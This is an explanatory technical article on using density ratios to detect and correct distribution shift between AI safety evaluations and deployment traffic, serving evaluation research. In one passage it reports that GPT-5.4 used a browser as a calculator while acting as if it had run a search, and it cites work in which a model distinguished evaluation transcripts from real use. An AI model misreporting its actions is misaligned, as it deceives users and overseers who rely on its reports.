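# Limits of density ratio estimation for detecting distribution shift in language model alignment

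## Density ratios and the questions they are asked to answer

Density ratio estimation is a family of statistical methods that use only a sample from each of two probability distributions to estimate how much more likely an item is under one than under the other. It matters to language model alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers and users intend, because evaluators often have results for one body of text and need to draw conclusions about another.

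Suppose a developer has 1,000 transcripts from a safety evaluation, each graded for whether the model misbehaved, such as by lying about what it had done. The developer also has 100,000 ungraded conversations from real use of the same model and wants to know how often the model misbehaves in deployment. The failure rate in the evaluation may be a poor guide, because evaluators don't pick prompts the way users do. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026), a study from OpenAI, describes the usual evaluation suite as a mix of synthetic, handwritten and real prompts that evaluators chose for being difficult, severe or adversarial. The hope is that density ratios let the developer estimate the deployment rate from the 1,000 existing grades, by weighting each grade according to how typical its transcript is of deployment.

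### The weighting identity

Call the distribution behind the graded transcripts the source, P, and the distribution behind the deployed conversations the target, Q. Let x be a text (here, a conversation up to the reply that the graders judge), let p(x) and q(x) be its probabilities under the two distributions, and let f(x) be the chance that the model misbehaves on it. The grades give an estimate of E_P[f], the average of f over the source. The developer wants E_Q[f], the average over the target. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) connects them:

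E_Q[f] = Σ q(x) f(x) = Σ p(x) · (q(x)/p(x)) · f(x) = E_P[w f]

The factor w(x) = q(x)/p(x) is the density ratio, also called the importance weight. The identity requires p(x) to be above zero wherever q(x) is. Otherwise, some target text would need a weight with a zero denominator, as Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer (2009) point out in *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift*. The identity also requires f to be the same for source and target. This situation is called covariate shift, where the inputs change between source and target but the expected outcome for a given input stays the same.

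Here is the developer's problem with only two kinds of conversation in it.

| | Coding | Personal advice |
|---|---|---|
| Share of evaluation transcripts (P) | 80% | 20% |
| Share of deployed conversations (Q) | 30% | 70% |
| Weight w | 0.375 | 3.5 |
| Graded transcripts | 800 | 200 |
| Failures among them | 80 | 4 |

The raw failure rate is 84 in 1,000, or 8.4%. With weights, the coding failures count for 80 × 0.375 = 30 and the advice failures for 4 × 3.5 = 14, which makes 44 in 1,000, or 4.4%. The four advice failures contribute almost a third of that estimate. One more advice failure would have raised it to 4.75%, while one more coding failure would have raised it only to about 4.44%.

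The covariate shift assumption nearly holds by construction for complete inputs. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) uses weights to predict a model's score on a new coding benchmark from its results on an old one. It starts from the observation that, with the model and the metric fixed, the expected score depends only on the distribution of prompts. But in practice the comparison uses some representation of the text, which in the table is only a topic label. If the evaluation's advice prompts were handwritten to trigger failures and the users' advice questions are mundane, the 2% failure rate from the evaluation doesn't carry over to users, even though both sets are labeled "personal advice". Differences outside the text, such as tools that respond differently in testing and in production, also break the assumption.

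### Getting the ratio from a classifier

Importance sampling is much older than the problem of unknown densities. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, trace it to the early 1950s, when it was used to reduce the variance of Monte Carlo simulations. In such simulations, the statistician chooses the source distribution and can usually compute the weights. Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) applied the weights to model fitting. Shimodaira showed that when the model is too simple to be exactly right, the best weight in large samples is the density of an input in the population divided by its density in the observed data.

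The ratio still has to be estimated. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) say in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* that estimating p and q separately and dividing tends to work poorly, because densities are hard to estimate in high dimensions. They instead estimated the ratio directly, using a method they first presented in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* (2007).

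The direct route most natural for text goes through an ordinary classifier. Pool n_P source texts with n_Q target texts and train the classifier to tell them apart. Let c(x) be the probability it gives that x is a target text. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated, Bayes' rule fixes what c(x) must be:

c(x) = n_Q q(x) / (n_Q q(x) + n_P p(x))

Dividing c(x) by 1 − c(x) cancels the denominator and leaves n_Q q(x) / (n_P p(x)). Multiplying by n_P/n_Q then removes the effect of the sample sizes:

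w(x) = (n_P/n_Q) · c(x)/(1 − c(x))

Bickel and colleagues derive this formula and note that Prentice and Pyke used a similar one in 1979 for medical case-control studies. The formula is appealing because the classifier models a single yes-or-no variable, so no one has to model the probability of a conversation.

In the example, the pool holds 800 evaluation transcripts and 30,000 deployed conversations about coding, so c = 30,000/30,800 = 0.974. The odds are 37.5, and multiplying them by 1,000/100,000 recovers the weight of 0.375. For advice, c = 70,000/70,200 = 0.997, the odds are 350 and the weight is 3.5. Both probabilities are close to 1 because the deployed sample is a hundred times larger. They differ by only about two percentage points, but one weight is nine times the other, so small errors in c(x) can become large errors in w(x).

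### Measuring the size of a shift

Several numbers describe how far apart P and Q are, and each answers a slightly different question.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. In the example it is 0.5, because coding makes up 80% of one distribution and 30% of the other. Under pure covariate shift, a failure rate can't change by more than this distance.

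The KL divergence from target to source is the average of the log density ratio under the target distribution, E_Q[log w], in nats when the logarithm is natural. In the example, it is 0.3 × log 0.375 + 0.7 × log 3.5, or about 0.58 nats.

The second moment of the weights, E_P[w²], matters most for correction. The weights average 1 over the source, so their second moment is 1 plus their variance, or exactly 1 when there is no shift. In the example, it is 0.8 × 0.375² + 0.2 × 3.5² = 2.56. Dividing the number of source examples by the second moment gives the effective sample size, roughly how many equally weighted examples the sample is equivalent to. With 1,000 examples, this is about 390. In practice, one computes it from the weights as (Σw)²/Σw², which equals k when k transcripts share all the weight equally.

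Agapiou and colleagues justify this use of the second moment by bounding the error of the weighted average, with the weights rescaled to sum to one. If ρ is the second moment and N is the number of source examples, the mean squared error is at most 4ρ/N for any outcome between −1 and 1, and at most ρ/N for a failure rate, which lies between 0 and 1. The bound covers the worst possible pattern of failures, so it is loose in the example. It gives a typical error of up to 5 percentage points, while the actual standard error is about 0.8 points. To get a standard error that small by direct measurement, the developer would have to grade around 700 randomly chosen deployed conversations. The effective sample size of 390 is too low here as a measure of precision because it depends only on the weights, and most of the failures are among the coding transcripts, where the weights are low.

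The same paper shows that the second moment of the density ratio, ρ, is at least exp(KL). This lower bound is only about 1.8 at a divergence of 0.58 nats, but it is about 148 at 5 nats, where 1,000 transcripts have an effective sample size of less than seven. Divergence tends to grow with the length of the text.

### Detection, correction and relevance

People use density ratios for three tasks that are easy to confuse. The first is detection, which means determining whether P and Q differ at all. The second is correction, which means working out what the source results imply about the target. The third is assessing relevance, which means determining whether the difference changes anything that a safety decision depends on.

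In *Covariate shift adjustment*, Gonzalez Poses and Volker both detect and correct for shift in a table of 1,338 insurance records, which is much easier to work with than text. They fitted a regression to customers in the southern United States and used it to predict charges in the north. A permutation test on the estimated ratio rejected the hypothesis that the two groups had the same input distribution (p < 0.001), while a random split of the same data gave p = 0.38. Weighting the southern records then raised the share of variance that the regression explained in the north from 0.67 to 0.70, close to the 0.71 reached by a regression fitted to the northern data itself. However, the correction assumes that only the inputs differed between the regions, which they say they cannot know, while the detection result doesn't depend on that assumption.

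With language data, a shift can be very easy to detect and impossible to correct by reweighting. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as evaluations or real traffic. It flagged 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each category of traditional evaluation as evaluations, but only 5.38% of production conversations. Much of this difference came from format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. Suppose someone tried to correct for the shift using this verdict as the only feature. Even at the more favourable figure of 98.9%, only 11 of 1,000 evaluation transcripts would be classified as production. Those 11 would have to represent 94.6% of deployed traffic, with a weight of 86 each, and the effective sample size would be about 12. Adding more features can only lower it. At 100%, no evaluation transcript would be classified as production,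 so none could be reweighted to represent that 94.6%.

Weighted estimates can be badly wrong without looking wrong. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared weighted estimates of rare failures with direct counts. Where the source sample covered the target worst, the estimates fell far below the count, except when the sample happened to include one rare failure, which alone pushed the estimate far above the count. An evaluator who sees one of the low estimates is reassured and has no obvious sign that it is wrong.

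Whether a shift is relevant is a separate question, because its size is a poor guide to its consequences. If every system prompt contains the date, and the evaluation ran in March and the deployment in April, any classifier that sees the date separates the samples perfectly. The total variation distance is then 1 and no source text has a usable weight, but the model very probably misbehaves just as often as before.

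The opposite case is more worrying. Suppose some kind of request makes up one evaluation prompt in 10,000 and one deployed conversation in 1,000, and the model misbehaves on half of such requests and nowhere else. The failure rate rises tenfold, from 5 to 50 per 100,000. (For scale, Williams and colleagues measured a rate of about 35 per 100,000 for one real misbehaviour of GPT-5.4, which used the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.) But the total variation distance between the two distributions is below 0.001, and 1,000 evaluation transcripts have an effective sample size of about 992. Nine times out of ten, those transcripts contain no such request, so the weighted estimate of the failure rate is zero. A test for shift wouldn't help either, because samples of this size can't reliably show that the requests are rarer in the evaluation.

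Someone therefore has to check outcomes in the target. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, design a test that should raise an alarm only when the model's expected loss on the target exceeds its loss on the source by more than a preset tolerance. Their method needs true labels for at least some target examples. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, supplement a small number of true labels with machine-made labels for many more examples, and use the true ones to remove the bias. They note that monitoring without target labels requires assumptions about the deployed model's calibration that are hard to validate. *Failing Loudly* (2018) suggests a cheaper heuristic: label the examples that the classifier most confidently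 assigns to the target and check the model on those. The density ratio then only helps choose which examples to label, so the weights can be less accurate than correction would require.

The cause of a shift can matter as well as its size. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) observe in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that the same change in the data can come from a change in the population or from a fault in the pipeline that prepares the inputs, and that estimating the effect on the model requires knowing which. The tolerance itself is a judgement about harm, since an extra 45 failures per 100,000 might be trivial if the failures are clumsy formatting and unacceptable if they are help with a weapon.

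### Three settings in alignment

In evaluation against deployment, the source is a set of graded test transcripts and the target is real traffic, as in the developer's problem above. In reward modelling, developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of replies, then use it to score a language model (the policy) during further training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats the policy's drift away from the replies those people judged as a distribution shift. In preference data against actual users, the source is a set of judgements by paid annotators and the target is the people who will use the model. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), these annotators work inside managed data production systems.

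Covariate shift describes some of these better than others. It fits changes in what users ask fairly well, and *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026), which trained 81 models to study such changes, treats them as covariate shift. In reward modelling, the density ratio does not even require a classifier, since both policies assign explicit probabilities to every reply. Preference data is harder to describe as covariate shift. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) does so by including the rater's demographic traits in the inputs, alongside the content. But *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) finds that preference datasets differ in all three of their prompts, responses and labelling policies. If annotators and users would judge the same reply differently, no weight computed from the text alone can correct for the difference.

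## Choosing which features of the text to compare

The classifier estimates the density ratio for h(x), a numerical representation of the text such as an embedding or a list of word counts. The weights can therefore correct only for differences that the evaluator's chosen representation preserves, even when the whole difference between source and target lies in the text.

### The ratio on a representation is an average

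Let w_h(z) be the probability of the representation value z under the target divided by its probability under the source. To get w_h(z) from the full ratio w, we sum the target probability q(x) = p(x)w(x) over all texts x that h maps to z, then divide by the total source probability of the same texts.

q_h(z) = Σ_{x: h(x)=z} q(x) = Σ_{x: h(x)=z} p(x) w(x)

w_h(z) = q_h(z) / p_h(z) = E_P[w(X) | h(X) = z]

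So each text gets the average weight of all the source texts that share its representation.

Averaging makes the weights less extreme and lowers their second moment by exactly E_P[(w − w_h)²]. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, prove this in a more general form for causal estimates. Discarding information can therefore only raise the effective sample size, at least when the weights are the true ones. The gain in precision is real, but the estimate may now be precise about the wrong quantity. If f_h is the average misbehaviour rate among source texts with the same representation, the error is

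E_Q[f] − E_P[w_h f] = E_P[(w − w_h)(f − f_h)]

This is zero if the representation determines either the weight or the misbehaviour rate. More generally, omitting a feature does harm only if the feature is related to both. Omitting the date in the system prompt, for instance, does no harm.

Suppose the model can use tools, such as a browser, in 1% of source texts and 20% of target texts, and that it misbehaves far more often when it has them. The system prompt lists the tools, but the evaluator's representation covers only the user's messages, and users write the same sorts of messages whether or not the model has tools.

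| | With tools | Without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Share of source texts (P) | 1% | 99% |
| Share of target texts (Q) | 20% | 80% |
| Misbehaviour rate | 5% | 0.01% |
| Weight if h includes tool access | 20 | 0.81 |
| Weight if h omits it | 1 | 1 |

The true misbehaviour rate rises 17-fold, from about 0.06% in the source to 1.0% in the target. Weights that account for tool access recover the 1.0% on average. Their second moment is about 4.65, so 1,000 transcripts have an effective sample size of about 215. If the compared features omit tool access, every text gets the average weight of 1. The effective sample size is then the full 1,000, but there is no shift in these features for a test to detect, and the estimated rate stays at 0.06%.

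Including the feature removes the bias, but 1,000 transcripts are still too few. Only about ten of them involve tools, and in about 60% of samples this size, none of those ten contains a failure, so the weighted estimate is close to zero. Each failure with tools adds two percentage points to the estimate. Its standard error is about 1.4 points, compared with 0.08 for the estimate that ignores tools, so an evaluator who chose between them by their error bars would choose the biased one.

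Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021) prove in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* that an invertible map leaves the true ratio unchanged at every point, and they use such maps to make the ratio easier to fit. The averaging identity gives the same result for texts, since under an invertible map each average covers a single text. Two different texts rarely get exactly the same embedding, so in principle an embedding may also leave the ratio unchanged. In practice, the comparison misses whatever the classifier can't extract from the embedding with the available samples. A logistic regression and a large neural network trained on the same embeddings can therefore miss different things.

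### Token probabilities

A language model gives a probability to each successive token (a word or part of a word), and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the text. With one model of the source and another of the target, an evaluator can estimate the density ratio by dividing one model's probability for the text by the other's. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* takes roughly this approach, using two generative models to estimate how probable each prompt is under the old benchmark and the new one. In principle this approach uses the whole text, but the probabilities have to be accurate.

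Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023) compared token probabilities with a classifier on embeddings in *Text-Transport*. They used three datasets with readers' responses to both source and target texts, and predicted the average target response from the source responses. To get the token probabilities, they gave GPT-3 a one-line description of the source or the target and recorded the probability it then assigned to each text. Their baseline was a model trained to predict responses on the source and then applied to the target. The errors below are in standard deviations of the target response.

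| Source and target | Baseline | Embedding classifier | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of musical instruments, of office supplies | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.035 |
| Mostly positive sentences, mostly negative ones | 0.903 | 0.832 | 0.378 |
| Comments on Reddit, on Gab | 0.351 | 0.257 | 0.943 |

The first row is a best case, since the responses are semi-synthetic and the "classifier" used the true probabilities, which the researchers knew because they had made the split themselves. In the other two rows, each method does better once. On the Reddit and Gab comments, the token probabilities gave a central estimate very close to the truth, but the confidence interval was so wide that it covered both the source and the target average. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the imprecision of steering a model with a prompt and to the tiny probability of any particular text, because dividing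 one such number by another magnifies minute differences between them. For longer texts, they also averaged the sentence probabilities, which doesn't give the probability of the whole text. The experiment is therefore better evidence about prompted models than about models trained on each distribution.

Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, is a weaker substitute because it involves only one of the two distributions. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* fine-tuned models on one set of real user prompts and computed their perplexity on prompts from other periods, places and groups of users. Perplexity differed less from its values on random splits of the data than the embedding-based measures did from theirs. The paper speculates that the models had already seen so much text in pretraining that little in the new prompts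 was hard to predict.

### Word counts

Counting words takes little compute, and it came into language model work as a way to select training data. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, wanted to search The Pile, a collection of 1.6 billion text examples, for documents that resembled a target such as Wikipedia and books. Developers of models such as GPT-3 had done this with a classifier and a noisy threshold, which gave no guarantee about the distribution of the selected text.

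Xie and colleagues instead list the words and adjacent word pairs in each document and hash them, which means assigning each to one of 10,000 buckets by a fixed rule. They then estimate how common each bucket is in the target and in the raw collection. If z_j is a document's count for bucket j, and b_Q(j) and b_P(j) are the bucket's frequencies in the target and the raw collection, the weight follows from

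log w_h = Σ_j z_j · log(b_Q(j)/b_P(j))

The last step samples documents with probabilities proportional to their weights. The whole procedure selected 100 million documents in 4.5 hours on one machine.

The method worked well for selecting training text. Models trained on its selections averaged 82.3% on GLUE, a set of language understanding tasks, against 80.3% with random selection and 79.9% with the older classifier method. Across eight selection methods, models did better when the word counts of the selected text were closer to those of the target (r = 0.82). A preliminary version with neural features did no better than word counts. Later data selection studies, including *DsDm* (2024) and *Investigating the Impact of Data Selection Strategies on Language Model Performance* (2025), used the method as a baseline.

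This success may not carry over to evaluation. Someone selecting training data needs a useful sample from an enormous pool, so a somewhat wrong weight means only a somewhat less suitable document, but an evaluator needs the weighted average to be right. Xie and colleagues also rely on a web-scale collection to contain everything in the target, which an evaluator can't assume of 1,000 transcripts. They acknowledge that word counts capture only superficial overlap. If the text includes the system prompt, word counts can reflect which tools are named, but they would hardly change if a condition in a maths problem were changed so that the usual method of solution failed.

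### Embeddings

Embeddings can reflect meaning as well as wording, and they reveal shifts that barely change perplexity. The study of user prompts measured these shifts with MAUVE, a similarity score that compares two sets of texts through their embeddings and approaches 0 as the sets diverge. Random samples of the same prompts scored 0.96 on average. Prompts from different periods scored 0.54, prompts from different user groups 0.61 and prompts from different places 0.05.

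These scores do not track the consequences of a shift very well. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* compared models trained on source prompts with models trained on prompts like the target's. The source-trained models lost 44% of the comparisons when the shift was over time and 87% when it was between user groups, although the embeddings showed a slightly larger shift over time. Part of this gap may come from the design, because the competing models in the time comparison were also trained on the older months, which made them more similar to the source-trained models. Still, general-purpose embeddings are trained for other purposes, so the differences they emphasise need not be the ones that affect the outcome an evaluator cares about.

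### Yes/no features and single scores

Alternatively, the evaluator can write down which differences matter. In *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021), users write slicing functions, short rules that answer a yes/no question about a text, such as whether it contains the word "man". The weights depend only on the answers. Since a fixed set of questions has a limited number of possible answers, the weights can't grow without limit, and properties that shift without affecting the outcome don't affect the weights. However, the estimate is biased whenever the user misses a property that both shifts and matters. This bias is a separate term in the paper's error bound, and more data doesn't reduce it.

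The experiments tested how well reweighted source results predicted a classifier's accuracy on the target. When the source and target comments mentioned social groups in different proportions, the unweighted accuracy was off by 1.6 percentage points. Weights based on eight yes/no labels for those groups cut the error to 0.12 points, and crude keyword rules worked equally well. Weights from an ordinary classifier trained on the text's features reduced the error further, to 0.03 points.

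The hand-written features gave smaller errors on a harder shift, from SNLI to MNLI. Both datasets test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, but MNLI draws on many more genres. Chen and colleagues used slices based on the evaluated model's predictions and how uncertain they were. The average error over eight models was 3.6 points with these slices, 5.5 with the classifier weights and 6.2 with no weights. The largest errors were 5.9, 17.9 and 15.6 points, respectively.

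A third test shows how badly a plausible feature can mislead. HANS is a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first, which can lead models to conclude that the second follows from the first. Word overlap is the obvious slice, but weighting on it alone gave an error of 16.9 points. The overlapping source examples were poor stand-ins for the target because the second sentence nearly always followed in them, whereas in HANS it follows only half the time. Adding slices for negation, sentence structure and the model's uncertainty reduced the error to 5.9. A fine-tuned classifier gave an error of 1.2 on its own, and 0.6 when its predictions were added as another slice. However, the researchers had mixed 1% of HANS into the source data, and the classifier separated those examples perfectly from the rest. Without them, the source data would have contained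 no suitable examples to weight.

More recent work on language models still weights on a few chosen variables. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) estimates a deployment score by weighting each evaluation item according to how common its profile is in deployment. The method assumes that covariate shift holds for the profile alone.

The smallest representation is a single number, such as a reward model's score or a model's loss, and some work on reward modelling fits its weights on such values. By the error formula, one number is enough if it determines the misbehaviour rate, even if it discards other information about the text. But an evaluator who had such a number would barely need the graded transcripts. With a real score, texts with equal scores may misbehave at different rates in the source and the target.

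### Bounding the bias from what is left out

*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) separates the observed part of a shift, which the representation captures, from the omitted part. The usual corrections deal only with the observed part. A feature can be omitted because it lies outside the text, like a trait of the person who wrote or labelled it, or because an encoder loses it when turning the text into numbers, even though a human reader would notice it.

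They extend the theorem of Chernozhukov and colleagues to language models and bound the resulting bias by a product of five terms:

|bias| ≤ ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

The tool-access example is simple enough to fill in every term.

| Term | Meaning | Tool-access example |
|---|---|---|
| σ | Root mean squared error when predicting outcomes from the representation | 0.0245 |
| ν | Square root of the second moment of the observed weights | 1 |
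| C_Y | Square root of the share of the remaining variation in outcomes that the omitted features explain | 0.203 |
| C_D | Square root of the proportional increase in the second moment when the weights include the omitted features | 1.91 |
| ρ | Correlation between the missing part of the weight and the missing part of the predicted outcome | 1 |

The product is 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points, which equals the gap between the estimate of 0.06% and the true rate of 1.0%. (Lin and colleagues' printed definition of ρ is a squared correlation, but the formula needs the unsquared correlation, as in the original theorem.) With the true values, the product always equals the size of the bias. It becomes a bound when the evaluator uses the largest plausible values.

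The evaluator can estimate σ and ν from the data. The other three terms depend on features that the evaluator doesn't have, so they require assumptions. Setting ρ to 1 is cautious, sometimes far too cautious. Chernozhukov and colleagues give an example in which the omitted variable explains all the remaining variation in both the treatment (which corresponds to the weight here) and the outcome, yet causes no bias because the two missing parts are uncorrelated.

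They also compare their approach with an older one, which caps the factor by which an omitted feature can change the odds for any single case. The cap is a stronger assumption than the bias formula needs, because the bias depends on averages. In the tool-access example, the cap would have to be at least 20, because including the feature multiplies the weight of a text with tools by 20. A cap of 20 alone would allow C_D² to be as high as 18, but its actual value is about 3.6.

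### A test on mathematics problems

To see how large the omitted part can be, Lin and colleagues tried to predict GPT-4.1's performance on altered maths problems from its performance on the originals. The source was MATH, a set of high school competition problems, and the targets came from *MATH-Perturb* (2025), which rewrites those problems. Simple perturbations change surface details such as the numbers, while hard perturbations change the problem fundamentally, so that a shortcut that solves the original fails. Lin and colleagues expected GPT-4.1 to have seen MATH during training but not the altered versions.

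They used a doubly robust estimate, which combines the weights with a model that predicts the outcome, and is consistent if either the weights or the model is correct. The estimate was too optimistic for both kinds of perturbation, and more so for the hard ones. Double robustness doesn't help here because the weights and the outcome model use the same representation, so any feature it leaves out is missing from both.

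Lin and colleagues then increased the assumed strength of the omitted features, ρ·C_Y·C_D, until the worst-case estimate matched the true performance. The strength they inferred was much larger for hard perturbations than for simple ones. They repeated this with representations from two lexicons that sort words into categories, three older neural encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and MiniLM) and GPT-4.1 itself. GPT-4.1's representation did best on the hard problems, with the lowest upper limit on the strength of the features it omitted.

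The overlap measure ν² can mislead when used to compare representations. On the hard problems, it was close to 1 for most of the weaker representations and much larger for GPT-4.1's. A value near 1 means almost no loss of effective sample size, which is normally good, but the averaging identity shows that it can occur because the encoder has missed the difference between the original problems and their hard variants. If an encoder places an original problem and its hard variant at almost the same point, both get nearly the same weight, so all the weights end up close to 1, as does their second moment. In the bound, C_D²ν² equals E_P[w²] − E_P[w_h²], so any amount by which a weak encoder lowers the observed second moment is added to the omitted term.

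A trivial difference in formatting or an overfitted classifier would also raise ν², so a larger value doesn't prove that a representation has captured the differences that matter. GPT-4.1's good result is partly arithmetic, since the inferred strength is the performance gap divided by σν, and a larger ν lowers it even if the gap stays the same. The Empath lexicon produced a large negative ν². A second moment can't be negative, so the estimate was invalid, and Lin and colleagues take this as a possible sign that overlap had failed severely.

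### What benchmarking can settle

Nobody can measure the omitted terms directly, so Lin and colleagues suggest benchmarking them against available features. An evaluator can drop some known features from the representation and calculate C_Y, C_D and ρ as if those were the missing ones. The evaluator can also treat a richer encoder as the complete representation and measure what a simpler one loses.

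They tested whether a given assumed strength is useful by applying the second method when training models to minimise the worst-case loss. Performance on the target first improved as the assumed strength rose and then declined. The best value was about 0.8 for predicting how positive a sentence seems to readers, when the source and target differed in what the writers had intended. It was about 0.06 for detecting hate speech on Gab with data from Reddit. No default value looks safe, because the best value differed more than tenfold between these two tasks.

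An evaluator can use benchmarking to check whether a conclusion would still hold if another feature as important as, say, the topic were missing, but not to show that the missing feature is no more important than that. In the tool-access example, every property of the users' messages has the same distribution in source and target. Dropping any of these properties gives a C_D of zero, so the benchmark suggests no bias, even though the estimate is too low by a factor of 17.

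Labels from the target would expose the error, and Lin and colleagues used them to infer the strength of the omitted features in the maths test. But an evaluator with enough target labels can estimate the failure rate directly, so the inferred strength is mainly useful for a later release, and only if the next shift resembles the last one. For tool access, a simpler remedy is to read the list of tools from the system prompt and add it to the representation as a yes/no feature, but someone must first suspect that tools matter.

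## Testing whether a shift exists and what classifier accuracy implies

If a classifier separates source texts from target texts better than chance on held-out texts, the two distributions differ. This test can reveal a difference that nobody suspected. The classifier's error rates also limit how useful the source results can be after reweighting, and this limit can be calculated before estimating any weights.

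### The classifier two-sample test

A two-sample test is a procedure for deciding whether two samples could have come from the same distribution. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe a version that uses a classifier, an idea they trace to Friedman in 2003. It has five steps:

1. Pool equal numbers of source and target texts, and label each text with its origin.
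2. Shuffle the pool and split it into a training part and a held-out part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the origin.
4. Compute its accuracy on the held-out part.
5. Compute the p-value, which is the probability of an accuracy at least this high if both samples came from one distribution.

If the distributions are the same, the classifier can do no better than chance. Its accuracy on n held-out texts then averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). For n = 400, this is 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 55% gives a p-value of about 0.025.

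*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) mentions a permutation test as an alternative to this normal approximation. The evaluator keeps the classifier's scores fixed, shuffles the origin labels of the held-out texts 9,999 times and recomputes the accuracy each time. If k of the shuffles give an accuracy at least as high as the real labels do, the p-value is (k + 1)/10,000. The same paper also describes accuracy as a weak test statistic because it is discrete. A text that the classifier gives a 51% chance of coming from the target counts the same as one it gives 99%. A permutation test also works with statistics that use the scores directly, such as the AUC, which is the probability that a random target text scores higher than a random source text.

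With 1,000 evaluation transcripts and 100,000 deployed conversations, a classifier that always answers "deployment" is right 99% of the time. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) corrects for this imbalance by computing the error rate separately for each sample and averaging the two. One minus that average is the balanced accuracy, which is 50% for any classifier that ignores the text.

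Holding out texts for testing leaves fewer for training the classifier, but testing it on its training texts would let it score well by memorising them. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) calls accuracy measured on the training data overoptimistic and conjectures that a test based on it would be worse than one based on held-out data.

### False alarms

The p-value is correct only if the texts are independent, which evaluation prompts often aren't. Suppose two teams follow the same instructions, and each writes 20 prompt templates and fills every template with 50 sets of names and numbers. A classifier can memorise which templates came from which team and classify the held-out variants almost perfectly. The p-value is then tiny, but on new templates from the same teams the classifier would do no better than chance. Duplicates that fall on both sides of the split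 have the same effect. The remedy is to keep all variants of a template together when splitting the data and to shuffle the labels by template, which leaves the test with 40 independent units instead of 2,000.

Formatting, length and dates are real differences between the samples, but they may be irrelevant to the evaluator's question. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, started with benchmark prompts with a median length of 248 characters and user prompts with a median of 113. A classifier could have separated many of them by length alone, so Devbunova sampled user prompts to match the benchmark's length distribution, which left 1,076 of each. Dates could also separate samples. Williams and colleagues sampled GPT-5.2 conversations from December and January and GPT-5.4 conversations from March, so a mention of recent news could reveal which sample a conversation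 came from.

However, a test on length-matched samples can't detect a shift in length, which matters if long prompts cause more failures. It is safer to run the test with and without the suspected cue, and to read the held-out texts that the classifier assigned most confidently. Another useful check is to run the whole procedure on two random halves of the source, which should produce a p-value below 0.05 only about one time in 20.

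### Why a null result proves little

An accuracy near 50% may mean that the distributions are the same. It may also mean that the representation omits the difference, that the classifier can't use it or that the samples are too small. Statistical power, the probability of detecting a difference that exists, depends on the last two. Lopez-Paz and Oquab approximate it as

power ≈ Φ((ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²))

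where ε is the classifier's true accuracy minus 0.5, n is the number of held-out texts, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 1.645 for a test at the 5% level. With 1,000 held-out texts, the test detects a true accuracy of 55% about 94% of the time, but a true accuracy of 52% only about 35% of the time. Detecting the latter with 80% power takes about 3,900 held-out texts. Moving texts from the held-out part to the training part may raise ε, but it lowers n.

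Large differences in subject are easy to detect. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared machine learning papers from different fields, such as deep learning and neuroscience, a small neural network detected the difference every time, using 138 to 394 test examples per comparison. When both samples were papers on Bayesian methods, it falsely detected a difference in 0.2% of trials.

Rare differences are much harder to detect. In the earlier example, a request rises from one text in 10,000 to one in 1,000. If nothing else differs, even the best possible classifier has a balanced accuracy of only 50.045%, because it has to guess on all other texts. By the power formula, the test would need over seven million held-out texts. Someone who already suspected this kind of request could count it instead, and about 10,000 texts from each distribution would usually be enough.

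With enough data, even trivial differences become statistically significant. An accuracy of 50.5% on 100,000 held-out texts gives a p-value below 0.001. The p-value depends on both the size of the shift and the size of the sample, so the error rates are more informative.

### From error rates to weights

Let A be any event, meaning any yes/no property of a text, such as "the classifier assigns it to the target". Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability for any event, so every event gives a lower bound:

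total variation ≥ |P(A) − Q(A)|

If A is the set of texts the classifier labels as target, then Q(A) is the share of target texts it labels correctly and P(A) is the share of source texts it labels incorrectly. Q(A) − P(A) therefore equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1.

A similar argument works for the weights. The source texts in A have an average weight of Q(A)/P(A). Since the average of a square is at least the square of the average, these texts contribute at least P(A) × (Q(A)/P(A))² = Q(A)²/P(A) to the second moment. Adding the same term for all other texts gives

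E_P[w²] ≥ Q(A)²/P(A) + Q(not A)²/P(not A)

The two sides are equal only when the weight is constant within each group. The source probabilities are in the denominators, so the bound is largest when A is common in the target and rare in the source.

Minimising this expression over all possible error rates gives a second moment of at least 1 + 4t² when the total variation distance t is at most 0.5, and at least 1/(1 − t) when t is larger. Balanced accuracy alone therefore implies a lower bound on the second moment.

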